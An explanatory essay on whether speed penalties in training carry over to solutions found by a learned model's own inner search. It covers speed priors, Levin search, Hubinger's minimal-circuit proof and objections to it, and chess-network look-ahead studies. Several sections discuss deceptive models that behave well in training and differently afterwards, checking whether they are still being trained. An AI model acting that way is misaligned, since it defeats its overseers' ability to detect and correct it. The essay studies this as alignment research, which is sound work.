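# Do speed penalties on a learner carry over to the solutions its own internal search finds?

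## Speed penalties, simplicity preferences and programs that search

A speed penalty makes a training process favor programs that use less computation, so that of two programs that do a task equally well, it picks the faster. The idea comes from the theory of prediction, where it turned an ideal but uncomputable method into a computable one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, later hoped that a speed penalty would keep a training process from selecting AI systems that deceive it. Since 2019, they have also studied a complication that arises when the selected program itself searches for a solution and then runs it. The penalty then applies to the search and the solution together, so the solution could still be slow.

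### Short programs and fast programs

The outer learner is the training process. It searches a large space of candidate programs (for a neural network, all the possible settings of its weights) for one that scores well on a measure of performance. Usually many do. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, treats good performance as a constraint that every serious candidate satisfies. The outer learner's bias, or prior, determines which of these candidates it selects. This bias is its built-in tendency to land on some kinds of program more than on others.

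Suppose an outer learner has 130 dates, each with its weekday, and three programs reproduce all of them. The first counts forward a day at a time from a known date. The second applies a calendar formula. The third is a lookup table, which computes almost nothing because it stores the answers in advance and only has to find the date in its list. Their outputs can differ only on new dates, for which the table has no entry.

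A simplicity preference picks the program with the shortest description, however long that program runs. It is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Its purest version is the prior Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Ordinary neural network training seems to have a roughly similar bias, which may be part of why networks generalize to unseen inputs.

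Solomonoff's prior has two defects that bear on speed. No computer can calculate it. It also gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which was the complaint of Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*. If some machine produced the data we observe, he reasoned, that machine presumably had limited resources too. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, turned this into a postulate: take everything that no method can compute within time t, and its total probability should be at most inversely proportional to t. The speed prior is a prior that meets the postulate. It ranks programs, roughly, by

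cost = length in bits + log2(running time in steps)

and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study the version that gives each program a weight of 2^(−cost), which is the same as 2^(−length) divided by the running time.

The table below lists the three weekday programs with invented figures (real code would be longer). The last column instead uses a penalty proportional to running time, set here at one bit per step.

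| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log2(steps) | Length + steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting day by day | 40 | 1,048,576 (2^20) | 60 | 1,048,616 |
| Calendar formula | 45 | 1,024 (2^10) | 55 | 1,069 |
| Lookup table | 400 | 16 (2^4) | 404 | 416 |

Length alone favours counting, the speed prior favours the formula, and the proportional charge favours the table. The speed prior is so lenient because it uses the logarithm of running time. Doubling the running time adds only one bit, so a program that is ten bits shorter than its rival can run about a thousand times longer and still score the same. Under the proportional charge, a million steps add a million bits, so length hardly matters.

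Schmidhuber's original prior is even more lenient. Filan and his co-authors show that, up to a constant factor, it weights a program by 2^(−2 × length) divided by its running time, so length counts twice. The counting program and the formula then tie at 100 each. The doubling comes from the coin-tossing procedure that defines the prior. A machine starts with a budget of one instruction. Whenever it has overrun the budget, it tosses a coin, and heads doubles the budget while tails ends the run. Whenever it needs a new bit of program, it tosses for the bit and halves the budget. Each bit of a program therefore requires two successful tosses, one to get the right bit and one to restore the halved budget, and the program needs further heads to cover its running time.

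Although the penalty is lenient, Filan and colleagues also prove that as a sequence of data grows, programs whose running time grows faster than that of another program for the same sequence lose their share of the weight entirely.

Alignment writers often use "speed prior" for any preference for fast programs, including penalties proportional to running time and hard limits on it. This loose usage is harmless except in arguments about trade-offs between program length and running time, where the exact rule matters a good deal. It also leaves open which running time counts. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* distinguishes a penalty on the most computation a program has available for any input from a penalty on the average amount it uses over the training tasks. Only the penalty on the average counts against a program that idles or misbehaves on easy inputs.

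Some of the literature penalizes circuit size instead. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest gates that reaches a given performance. Gate count is an unusual measure of speed because a circuit cannot skip work. A program can store a huge table and read one entry, but a circuit for the same table needs gates for every entry and uses them all on every input. A circuit that counts days likewise needs separate gates for each day it might have to count. The calendar formula would therefore probably do best under this penalty too, while the lookup table, which does best under the proportional penalty, does badly once it has many entries. In the discussion under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger notes that a minimal circuit has to be small in width as well as depth, whereas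 a giant table is wide.

Like circuits, ordinary neural networks carry out the same operations whatever the input. A designer who wants to penalize a network for time, and not just for size, therefore has to give it a way to stop early. One method attaches extra output layers partway through the network and rewards it for answering at an early one. Another lets the network run repeatedly on its own output and penalizes each pass.

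### Levin search

The quantity "length plus log of running time" also appears in a method for finding programs, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search, or universal search, applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all possible programs in parallel and gives each a share of the computing time equal to 2^(−length). Nobody can literally run infinitely many programs at once, so Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, set the method out in phases:

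1. In phase i, take every program of at most i bits.
2. Run each one for at most 2^(i − length) steps. In phase 3 a one-bit program gets four steps, a two-bit program two, and a three-bit program one.
3. Check whatever each program produces. If it solves the problem, stop.
4. Otherwise go on to phase i + 1, in which every earlier program gets twice as long and programs one bit longer join in.

A 45-bit program that needs 2^10 steps first gets enough time in phase 55, which is exactly its total penalty under the speed prior. So Levin search finds solutions in the order the speed prior ranks them, apart from rounding. It would find the calendar formula five phases before the counting program.

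The drawback is how long the search takes. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives an upper bound of 2^length times the running time of the successful program, including checking. If we ignore the checking, finding the calendar formula could take 2^55 steps, about 36 quadrillion, while the formula runs in 1,024. Schaul and Schmidhuber note that even a 50-bit solution means a slowdown by a factor of about 10^15, which explains why few people use the method unmodified. Still, the method is a clear example of a very slow search that finds a fast program.

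### When the selected program is itself a search

Levin search is a short program, and nothing prevents an outer learner from selecting it or something like it. A more familiar example is an outer learner that must find one program to sort the mail of thousands of people. For each person, the program receives 200 messages that the person has marked as junk or not junk, plus one new message to judge. People disagree about what junk is, so no fixed filter does well on everybody's mail. A program that does well might train a classifier (a rule that labels each message as junk or not junk) on the 200 marked messages, then run it on the new one.

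The training inside that program is a learned search, or inner search, and the classifier it settles on is the found solution. The outer learner selected only the program, which creates a different classifier for each person when it runs. Delegation here means that the best-scoring program searches for the solution rather than containing it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual term for a learned model that is itself an optimizer, "mesa-optimizer" (*mesa* is Greek for "below", as the counterpart of *meta*). A system counts as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The term "mesa-optimizer"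 refers to the whole model, not to an agent hidden inside it. Our mail program is a mesa-optimizer because it searches through classifiers for one that fits the marked messages.

A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, which the designers did not write. It is whatever objective happened to produce good performance during training, and it may diverge from the outer learner's objective in other situations. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of evolution, which selected human brains for spreading genes but produced brains that can decide against having children. In the mail program, the difference could be much less dramatic. Its inner search looks for classifiers that fit the 200 messages, and it may also favour short classifiers, fast ones, or neither.

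That leaves three separate things that can be fast or slow: the whole program, its search, and the found solution. For a program that searches once and runs the result once,

time of the whole program = time of the search + time of the found solution

and an outer learner that charges for running time sees only the total. The parts can differ wildly, as they do in Levin search, and the reverse case, a quick search that settles on a slow solution, is just as conceivable. A speed penalty has the property of forwarding if it also makes the inner search favour fast solutions. Nothing in the definition of a speed penalty guarantees that it does.

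### The hope for speed penalties, and Christiano's question

Whether a speed penalty carries over to a learner's internal search became a safety question because alignment researchers hoped the penalty would discourage deceptive models. A deceptive model behaves well in training because this serves another goal, and it would behave differently outside training, so it has to keep working out which situation it is in. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* describes this as an "am I out of training" check, which takes time that a model simply doing its task doesn't need. A preference for fast programs might, in the words of *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, "squeeze out" the extra thinking that deception requires. A preference for short programs gives no such protection, and there is an argument that it favours deceptive models. Speed penalties are also attractive because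 developers want cheaper computation anyway.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had raised the underlying question in 2018, before the term "mesa-optimizer" existed. *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* imagines searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, then relying on its future predictions. The search might find what Christiano calls a daemon, an algorithm that pursues its own goals and predicts well only because, for example, it has realized that good predictors survive selection. Under other conditions, it might give predictions that advance its goals at the user's expense. Christiano did not claim to know whether this was a real problem, but he wanted a strong argument that it was not. He asked whether we could at least be sure that the smallest circuit for a task contains no daemon.

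An obvious way to prove that minimal circuits contain no daemons would be to show that cutting the daemon out of a circuit leaves a smaller one that still does the task, so the original was not minimal. Christiano pointed out that if the daemon's workings are obfuscated, or scrambled into the rest of the circuit so that nobody can pick them out, no efficient procedure will turn the circuit into a smaller one that still works. A smaller circuit may still exist, but a proof would have to show that without building it, which he thought ruled out most of the obvious strategies. Hubinger's post the following year argued instead, using inner search, that minimal circuits can be deceptive.

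## The argument that the penalty is not passed on

Christiano leaned the other way, and in *Open question* he suspected that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves a daemon. Suppose a daemon uses complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and concludes that it should. A smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning and start from that conclusion, which would remove the possibility of the reasoning leading to a decision to predict badly.

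In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger allows that this may be right for circuits that solve a task directly, but his argument concerns circuits that first search for a solution. The solution is not part of such a circuit's design, because it exists only as data passing through the gates when the circuit runs. A circuit can therefore have no unnecessary gates and still find and run a solution with plenty of unnecessary reasoning, including reasoning about whether to behave well.

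### Fast searches and fast solutions

Hubinger's central claim is that the search that finishes soonest will not usually find the fastest algorithm. He returned to it in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), an essay written as a dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of speed penalties. A search under time pressure takes the first adequate algorithm it finds, which he calls the most "reachable" one. Similarly, a programmer with only a few hours to deliver a working program writes whatever comes to mind, and the result may run slowly.

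Some invented figures for the mail program illustrate this. Suppose its inner search tries classifiers one at a time until one fits the 200 marked messages. After a million steps it finds a short classifier that fits but takes 20,000 steps to judge the new message. If the search continued, it would find a classifier that takes only 1,000 steps, but not until step 30 million. A program that stops at the slow classifier uses 1,020,000 steps in all, while one that continues to the fast classifier uses 30,001,000. An outer learner that penalizes running time picks the program that stops early, although the classifier it finds is 20 times slower. If the two programs are equally long, even the lenient speed prior, which counts only the logarithm of running time, favors the program that stops early by nearly five bits.

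The faster classifier saves 19,000 steps each time it runs, so a program that runs it once gains by looking for it only if the extra search takes fewer than 19,000 steps. If the program finds a classifier once and then uses it on thousands of messages, it saves 19,000 steps on each message and can still gain after a much longer search.

Hubinger also claims that the most reachable algorithms are probably simple. He reasons that simple algorithms are by definition the easiest to specify, so they are likely to be the easiest to find. If a search tries programs in order of length, a program with ten extra bits comes up roughly a thousand times later, because there are about a million possible 20-bit programs and about a billion 30-bit ones. Such a search would never reach the 400-bit lookup table for weekdays. Fast programs often need extra bits because they gain their speed from stored answers,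 special cases and shortcuts.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives another reason to expect simple solutions, based on the data. If simple patterns account for most of what happens in the real world, a fast training procedure has to select models at least partly for simplicity, or the models will not predict well.

If both claims hold, a heavy speed penalty would lead the outer learner to select a program that searches quickly. That search would favour simple solutions, so the algorithm that ends up acting would be selected for simplicity far more than the designers intended. Hubinger considers such an algorithm highly likely to be deceptive, but that is a separate claim that needs its own arguments.

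The link between "reachable" and "simple" seems to me<br>

 looser than the claim about fast searches. A search has to run its candidates to test them, so slow candidates cost it time as well, and Levin search would come to the calendar formula before the shorter program that counts days. In neural networks it is even less clear which solutions are easy to reach. A commenter under *Musings on the Speed Prior* objects to drawing conclusions about networks from preferences over programs at all. In the commenter's view, what matters most is how likely a circuit is under the random settings from which training starts, and in extremely large networks a short or fast circuit that is unlikely there will barely affect the output. The comment is about outer learners, but an inner search inside a network could raise the same doubt.

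### The proof

The 2019 post also contains a formal proof. It treats each task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices. In each state the program picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A task T has five components, listed in the first five rows of the table. The mail example is simpler than most, because each task ends after a single judgement.

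| Symbol | Meaning | In the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| X | The set of possible states | 200 marked messages plus one new message |
| A | The set of possible actions | "Junk" and "not junk" |
| p(x) | The probability that the task starts in state x | How often such a message arrives |
| P(x, a, x′) | The probability that action a in state x leads to state x′ | Not needed |
| r(x, a) | The reward for action a in state x | 1 for a correct judgement, 0 for a wrong one |
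| π | A policy, which assigns an action to every state | A way of judging mail |
| V_T(π) | The total reward that π can expect on task T | The share of one person's messages that π judges correctly |
| V_T(π, x) | The same, for a start in state x | 1 or 0, depending on the message |
| C(π, x) | A test that is true if π behaves deceptively in state x | See below |

Hubinger uses "deceptive" broadly, for any policy that generalizes so badly that it produces a malign failure. A policy counts as deceptive if C is true in at least one state, even a rare one. A policy can therefore do well on a task and still be deceptive, if it misbehaves only in states that rarely come up in training. A junk filter can't be deceptive in the ordinary sense, so in the mail example C is true whenever the filter lets through a message that asks for the reader's bank password.

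The proof assumes that there is a set of tasks, S, for which the smallest adequate circuit searches for a policy and then runs it. Hubinger calls this circuit π_learn. "Adequate" means that its average return over the tasks reaches some threshold B:

average of V_T(π_learn) over all T in S ≥ B

In the mail example, S could contain 1,000 tasks, one for each person, and B could be 0.95. Then π_learn is the smallest circuit that judges 95% of messages correctly, averaged over the 1,000 people.

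The proof also assumes that S contains a task T_bad on which this search finds a deceptive policy. For one of the 1,000 people, for example, the search finds a classifier that lets password requests through.

Christiano had asked about the smallest circuit for a single problem, whereas these assumptions concern a whole set. Hubinger therefore joins the tasks into one large task, T*, as follows:

- The states of T* are the states of all the tasks in S. They stay separate, so each state belongs to exactly one of the original tasks.
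- In each state, the program has the same actions as in the original task and earns the same rewards for them.
- T* begins by picking one of the tasks at random, with equal probability, and then starts as that task would. If |S| is the number of tasks, this means p*(x) = p(x) / |S|.
- Within a task, one state leads to another with the same probability as before. The probability of crossing from one task into another is zero.
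- The threshold for T*, called B*, is equal to B.

The expected return of any policy π on the joined task is then

V_T*(π) = sum over all x of p*(x) × V_T*(π, x)

= sum over all T in S of (1/|S|) × [sum over all x in T of p(x) × V_T(π, x)]

= average of V_T(π) over all T in S

The first line is the definition of expected return. The second groups the states by the task they come from. V_T replaces V_T* in that line because a policy that starts in one task never leaves it and earns the usual rewards there. The expression in square brackets is V_T(π), which gives the third line. In the mail example, accuracy on the joined task is the average accuracy over the 1,000 people.

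A circuit therefore reaches the threshold on T* exactly when its average over S reaches the threshold. Since the same circuits qualify in both cases, the smallest is also the same, so π_learn is the minimal circuit for T*. T* contains every state of T_bad, including at least one in which π_learn behaves deceptively. T* is therefore a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

This works only if the circuit can already distinguish the original tasks. Otherwise the joined task, which keeps their states separate, would give the circuit new information, and a different circuit might be the smallest. In the mail example, the 200 marked messages already identify the task.

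### How much the proof establishes

A commenter under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* noticed that the proof uses no property of C, so it would work for any other predicate. If C meant "marks the message as junk", the same steps would prove that some single task has a minimal circuit that marks a message as junk. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that π_learn searches. It requires only a circuit that is minimal for the average over a set of tasks and deceptive on one of them.

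The commenter added that the reverse implication is trivial. If a single task has a deceptive minimal circuit, then a set containing only that task meets the conditions of the proof. So a minimal circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them if and only if a minimal circuit for a single task can be deceptive. On this reading, Hubinger has shown that two open questions are equivalent but has not answered either.

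Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made much more general and thought this worth exploring, but said he would be far less confident of its assumptions in other cases. The account of search is meant to make it plausible that a circuit like π_learn and a task like T_bad exist. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the formal part contributing little to the case. The formal part carries deception over from a set of tasks to a single task, so a reader who doubts that the set exists has no reason to accept the conclusion.

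Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit would plausibly search, and points to tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". People solve such tasks by machine learning, and he thinks it quite plausible that this is also the fastest way to solve all of them. He adds that a model may develop its own learning procedure without anyone asking for it, as long as its environment is diverse enough. He cites Ortega and colleagues, who call this spontaneous meta-learning (meta-learning is learning how to learn) and warn that designers cannot easily control what a model learns in this way. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also argues that, with enough variety of tasks and large enough models, preferences for simplicity and for speed both select programs that learn. The most direct objection to Hubinger's argument came from other commenters under his post,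 who replied that a truly fast program would contain the answers and would not need to search for them.

He does not construct a T_bad either. He thinks one probably exists if fast machine learning selects simple models and simple models tend to be deceptive. By his account, the argument reduces the question of whether minimal circuits are safe to the question of whether fast ways of training a model are safe. Showing that fast training procedures are safe on every task in the set would remove the counterexample.

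The proof also doesn't show how common such cases are. It requires only one deceptive task in S, and only one rare state within that task. Since the threshold applies to the average, the circuit may even do badly on T_bad. With 1,000 people in the mail example, it could misjudge every message that one of them receives and lose only a tenth of a percentage point. A single exception refutes a guarantee that is supposed to hold for every task, but a developer who hopes that a speed penalty will make deception rarer would need to know how often the exception arises.

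Hubinger therefore draws limited conclusions. In 2019 he wrote that penalizing running time could not be the whole solution but might be part of one. In 2022 he still doubted that speed penalties could solve safety problems on their own, but he thought that favoring speed more would probably make systems safer on the whole, at the risk of making them less competitive.

His conclusion is also limited to "natural" tasks, a term the post does not define. Some restriction is necessary, because a task that rewards deception has a deceptive minimal circuit. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* therefore states the conjecture only for tasks that do not require deception to solve. Joining tasks creates no new need for deception, so T* satisfies this restriction if the tasks in S do. It is harder to say whether a mixture of a thousand different tasks is natural, but people do train AI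 systems on such mixtures.

Other readers disagree about how convincing the argument is. A review under *Open question* credits Christiano's post with leading to a "promising framework for a negative answer", while *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) says "I don't fully buy the proof". The algebra is hard to fault, so any serious doubt has to be about the assumptions.

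### A good objective with a bad result

The minimal circuit in Hubinger's proof can fail even with a good objective, whereas the danger in *Risks from Learned Optimization* comes from what a learned model is optimizing for. The circuit searches for a policy that solves the problem and runs the one it finds, but on some input the easiest policy to find is deceptive. In the mail program, the inner search may look for a classifier that fits the marked messages, exactly as its designers wanted, and still settle on one that lets password requests through. Inspecting the objective would not reveal this fault, because it comes from the order in which the search reaches its candidates.

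Hubinger attributed this to the outer learner rewarding the circuit for being minimal but not for finding minimal circuits. He called closing this gap "forwarding the guarantee" and left open what kind of objective could do it. In a footnote, he rephrased the problem as a question about fixed points, asking which training processes produce models that use the same process when they train or search for something themselves.

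### Whether the problem is peculiar to speed

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the supporter of speed penalties answers that the problem may not be unique to them, and Hubinger concedes that a simplicity preference may not be a fixed point either. The simplest search algorithm need not measure simplicity the same way as the outer learner that selected it. For instance, an outer learner might measure length in one programming language and select a very short program that searches through classifiers in another. A classifier that is short in the first language can be long in the second, so the search may pass over it and settle on one that the outer learner would have ranked lower.

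The 2019 proof supports the same conclusion, because it doesn't depend on "minimal" referring to logic gates. Every line still holds if "shortest program" replaces "smallest circuit". If the shortest program for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is a single task whose shortest program is deceptive. Speed therefore has no special role in the formal argument.

The inner search may still depart further from a speed preference than from a simplicity preference. In Hubinger's concession, the simplicity preference is replaced by another kind of simplicity preference, whereas he expects a speed preference to be replaced by something else altogether. The contrast is less sharp for circuits. As he observes in the same essay, the number of gates is a kind of description length, so a preference for small circuits already includes a preference for simple ones. A penalty on running time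 on an ordinary computer does not include a simplicity preference, but the designer has to add something like one, because the penalty alone does not define a proper probability distribution over programs. On Hubinger's account, then, the inner search shifts an existing balance between speed and simplicity further towards simplicity.

Christiano pointed out in 2018 that almost all realistic learning procedures have a strong simplicity preference anyway, so he thought the question about minimal circuits had little importance in itself and valued it mainly for the concepts an answer would require. Nobody was relying on a simplicity preference to keep deceptive models out, so little protection is lost if an inner search measures simplicity in its own way. More would be lost with a speed penalty, because that protection was the reason for wanting one.

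## The objection that a fast program would not search at all

Hubinger's proof assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest adequate circuit searches for a policy before it acts. In the discussion under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah called this "pretty strange", since the circuit could simply contain the policy. People use machine learning to recognize images because nobody knows how to write the program directly, but a directly written program would run faster if somebody could find it. Shah argued that the pressure meant to remove deceptive reasoning should also remove the search and leave only its result.

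If he is right, forwarding doesn't matter. A program without an inner search doesn't find a solution by searching, so the speed penalty applies directly to the computation that produces the behaviour.

### Stored policies and good heuristics

Shah's simplest example of a fast program is a lookup table. In an environment without chance events, the table can be small because it only has to store one sequence of actions that works. Chance makes the table grow quickly, because 20 coin tosses can produce about a million different histories. Shah accepted that a table of that size might be too slow, but he expected that something like a table, built from more abstract parts, could still work. For several tasks, he suggested nested "if" statements that identify the task and then run the best policy for it.

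For the mail program, that would mean recognizing each of the 1,000 people from their marked messages and running a classifier stored for that person. Such a program would have no classifier for person 1,001. A different program could handle new people without searching, for instance by counting how often the words of the new message occur in the marked junk and in the rest. This fixed calculation never compares classifiers. It may or may not judge mail well enough.

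Hubinger and colleagues had come to a similar view earlier in 2019. They reasoned that when running time is penalized, the outer learner does better to work out useful heuristics during training than to leave the search to the program it produces. They therefore expected penalties on length to favour mesa-optimizers and penalties on time to disfavour them. They also conjectured, speculatively by their own description, that a circuit that solves a problem with the least depth or the fewest gates can't be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger's later argument requires this conjecture to be false for at least one large mixture of tasks.

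The same paper gives a reason why it might be false, which is that search becomes more useful as tasks become more diverse. In its model, the outer learner has P bits of optimization power to spend, and each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. A program that can contribute x bits of its own in every task costs the outer learner f(x) bits to find. The outer learner spreads what remains over N tasks, each of which needs a completely different policy, so the total for each task is

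(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, with invented figures, that P is 1,000 bits and that a search program contributing 20 bits to each task uses up 500 of them. With 10 tasks, a program that doesn't search gets 100 bits per task, while one that searches gets 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 tasks, they get 10 and 25 bits per task. Searching is better once there are more than 25 tasks. Hubinger and colleagues call the underlying model a toy model, and it leaves out the time the inner search takes, which a speed penalty would count.

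### When learning becomes cheaper than storing

Hubinger answered the lookup-table objection in a footnote to his post, agreeing that the minimal circuit probably would look like a table at first. But a table grows with every problem it covers, whereas a learning algorithm takes a constant amount of time per problem, so with enough problems the table must eventually need a larger circuit.

The number of tasks at which this happens depends on the sizes of the circuits. Suppose, with invented figures, that each stored policy takes 10,000 gates and that a circuit that learns takes 10 million, including the gates that run whatever it has learned. Ignoring the gates that recognize the task, policies for 1,000 tasks would also take 10 million gates, so the two designs are the same size at that point.

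| Number of tasks | Separate stored policies | Stored policies that share 9,000 gates | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 109,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,009,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,009,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 100,009,000 | 10,000,000 |

The third column accounts for policies that share parts. All junk filters have to split a message into words, for example, and a circuit needs only one set of gates for that. If the policies share 9,000 of their 10,000 gates, each extra task adds only 1,000 gates, and the learner doesn't use fewer gates than the combined circuit until there are almost 10,000 tasks. If each extra task adds only ten gates, the break-even point rises to about a million tasks.

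The extreme case of such sharing is the program Shah had in mind, in which one set of heuristics handles every task and adding tasks adds no gates. A learner would then need fewer gates only if the heuristics took more than 10 million. But sharing can also reduce the gates a learner needs, because the learner can include the common parts and search only for what differs. Which program needs fewer gates therefore depends on how much the tasks' best policies have in common, as well as on the number of tasks.

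The kind of penalty matters even more. On an ordinary computer, a program can hold a million policies in memory and pick one with 20 yes-or-no questions, without reading the rest. If running a policy takes 10,000 steps and learning takes 10 million, the program with stored policies is still almost 1,000 times faster than one that learns, even with a million tasks. It would stay faster for any number of policies a real computer could hold. Shah's objection is therefore very strong when the penalty is only on running time.

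The objection is weak under the speed prior, which penalizes a learner only ten bits for being 1,000 times slower. If each policy takes 10,000 bits and the learner takes 20,000, the prior favors the learner once there are at least three tasks. The objection has intermediate strength for minimal circuits, because a circuit's size grows with every stored policy and every step of learning.

Hubinger's other example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, a bowl-shaped function where going downhill always leads towards the bottom. Gradient descent finds the minimum by taking repeated downhill steps. There are infinitely many such functions, so no table could cover them all, and Hubinger would be surprised if anything beat gradient descent. Even for a large finite set, he thought, finding the right entry in a table could take quite a lot of computation.

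Shah conceded that a table fails on infinitely many inputs, although he noted that real programs receive only finitely many. He still expected the fastest program to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. In his view, one uses learning when one doesn't yet know enough to write those heuristics down.

Convex functions give some support to both the objection and the claim that fast programs search. For the simplest ones, quadratic functions, algebra gives the minimum without trying any points. But no such formula covers all convex functions, and without one, a step-by-step method such as gradient descent is hard to avoid. Gradient descent finds only a point here, though, and a point can't be slow or deceive anyone, so the example doesn't show that fast programs search for policies.

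### Tables that compress their answers

Marc Carauleanu examined the lookup-table objection in 2021, under Hubinger's guidance. He estimated that a table's length grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the time needed to find an entry grows only logarithmically. He expected a learner's length to grow logarithmically and its running time to stay constant at first. In the long run, its running time would also grow logarithmically, because the network would have to become larger to learn more tasks. If the two are about equally fast in the long run and the learner is much shorter, the speed prior will favour the learner.

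These growth rates are estimates, and they compare only how running times grow, so a learner whose time grows as slowly as a table's can still be a thousand times slower at every size. One commenter objected that a hash table finds an entry in constant time, no matter how many entries it holds. Another agreed that a table is always faster than learning when a program can skip the parts it doesn't need, but doubted that lookup time is constant, since the time to read the question and write the answer grows with their length.

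Carauleanu himself raised the more serious difficulty that a compressed table might also grow only logarithmically in length, in which case the speed prior would not clearly favor learning. He left this for further investigation.

In reply, a commenter asked why the compression wouldn't itself count as an inner algorithm. The example was chess endgames, the positions with few pieces left. Databases of perfect play for these positions take up several petabytes. A standard file compressor can't shrink the databases much, but the programs that generate them take up only kilobytes. The commenter expected a program selected for both size and speed to store a few megabytes of answers for the most common endgames and compute the others as needed. A learner trained on many board games could keep one general template for such computations and adapt it to each game.

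This compromise is plausible, and it grants most of Shah's point, since the program would search only in uncommon positions. But Hubinger's proof requires only one rare deceptive state, so the program would still be vulnerable to the problem even if it almost never searched during training.

### Training with a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) makes a different case, based on real training methods instead of ideal minimal programs. People expect inner search largely because a search is a short way to write down a complicated policy. Human programmers care about short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed. Vendrov's example has at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per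 step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

Within such a budget, an inner search uses computation and memory that could have gone into a better policy. The search does reduce description length, but Vendrov doubts that gradient descent rewards this enough to make up for the loss. He expects the result to be more like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

A fixed budget limits running time but, unlike a speed penalty, does not reward a network for using less than the limit. A network with computation to spare could therefore search without penalty, so Vendrov's argument assumes that a network can always put its whole budget to better use.

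Vendrov acknowledges that in an environment with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, there are no shortcuts and search takes little computation compared with the alternatives. A preference for simplicity could then be enough to produce an inner search. Evolution may also be a misleading precedent, because a genome has to describe a brain in far less information than the brain contains, which favours compact methods such as search. Current neural networks have no such bottleneck, although Vendrov thinks future training methods might.

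When asked how this fits with Hubinger's post, Vendrov replied that he was disputing a version of the post's premise. He was also asking what usually happens in training, while Hubinger wanted to know whether deception could be ruled out completely.

Much of the discussion under Vendrov's essay was about what counts as "search". Vendrov defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and he considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. On this definition, a thermostat doesn't search at all, because it only compares the temperature with a target. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, counts as search any general method that takes a problem and returns a plan that solves it. His definition includes human problem-solving, even though people spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and try few complete solutions. Vendrov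 thought this too broad, since it would seem to cover methods that calculate the best answer directly.

Some of the disagreement over whether trained networks search is therefore about what the word "search" means. Hubinger's argument, however, requires a program that produces a policy while it runs, using a procedure that the outer learner selected for being fast. The argument doesn't depend on how many candidates that procedure considers.

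### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which follows several possible moves and the replies to each. Vendrov, in the discussion under his essay, expected that the move-choosing network in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was not searching, though he was less sure of this than of his other examples. Researchers have since looked inside a similar network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine.

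The full engine combines the network with a hand-written search. The researchers studied only the network, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. Its developers trained it to match the results of the engine's search, but it has to produce its answer in a single pass through 15 layers. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the network makes the first and third moves and its opponent makes the second. They reasoned that if the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

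To find out, they altered a puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the network's internal values for a single square from the altered puzzle into its run on the original. Copying the middle-layer values for the square where the third move would land lowered the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

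They also found a component that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million comparable numbers in the network, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A small program trained to read the network's internal values identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when it read a network with random parameters.

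This is good evidence of look-ahead, though Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where look-ahead was likely. They followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, "what one might call *search*".

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave two different lines roughly equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if the two lines compete. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, but these were much weaker. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

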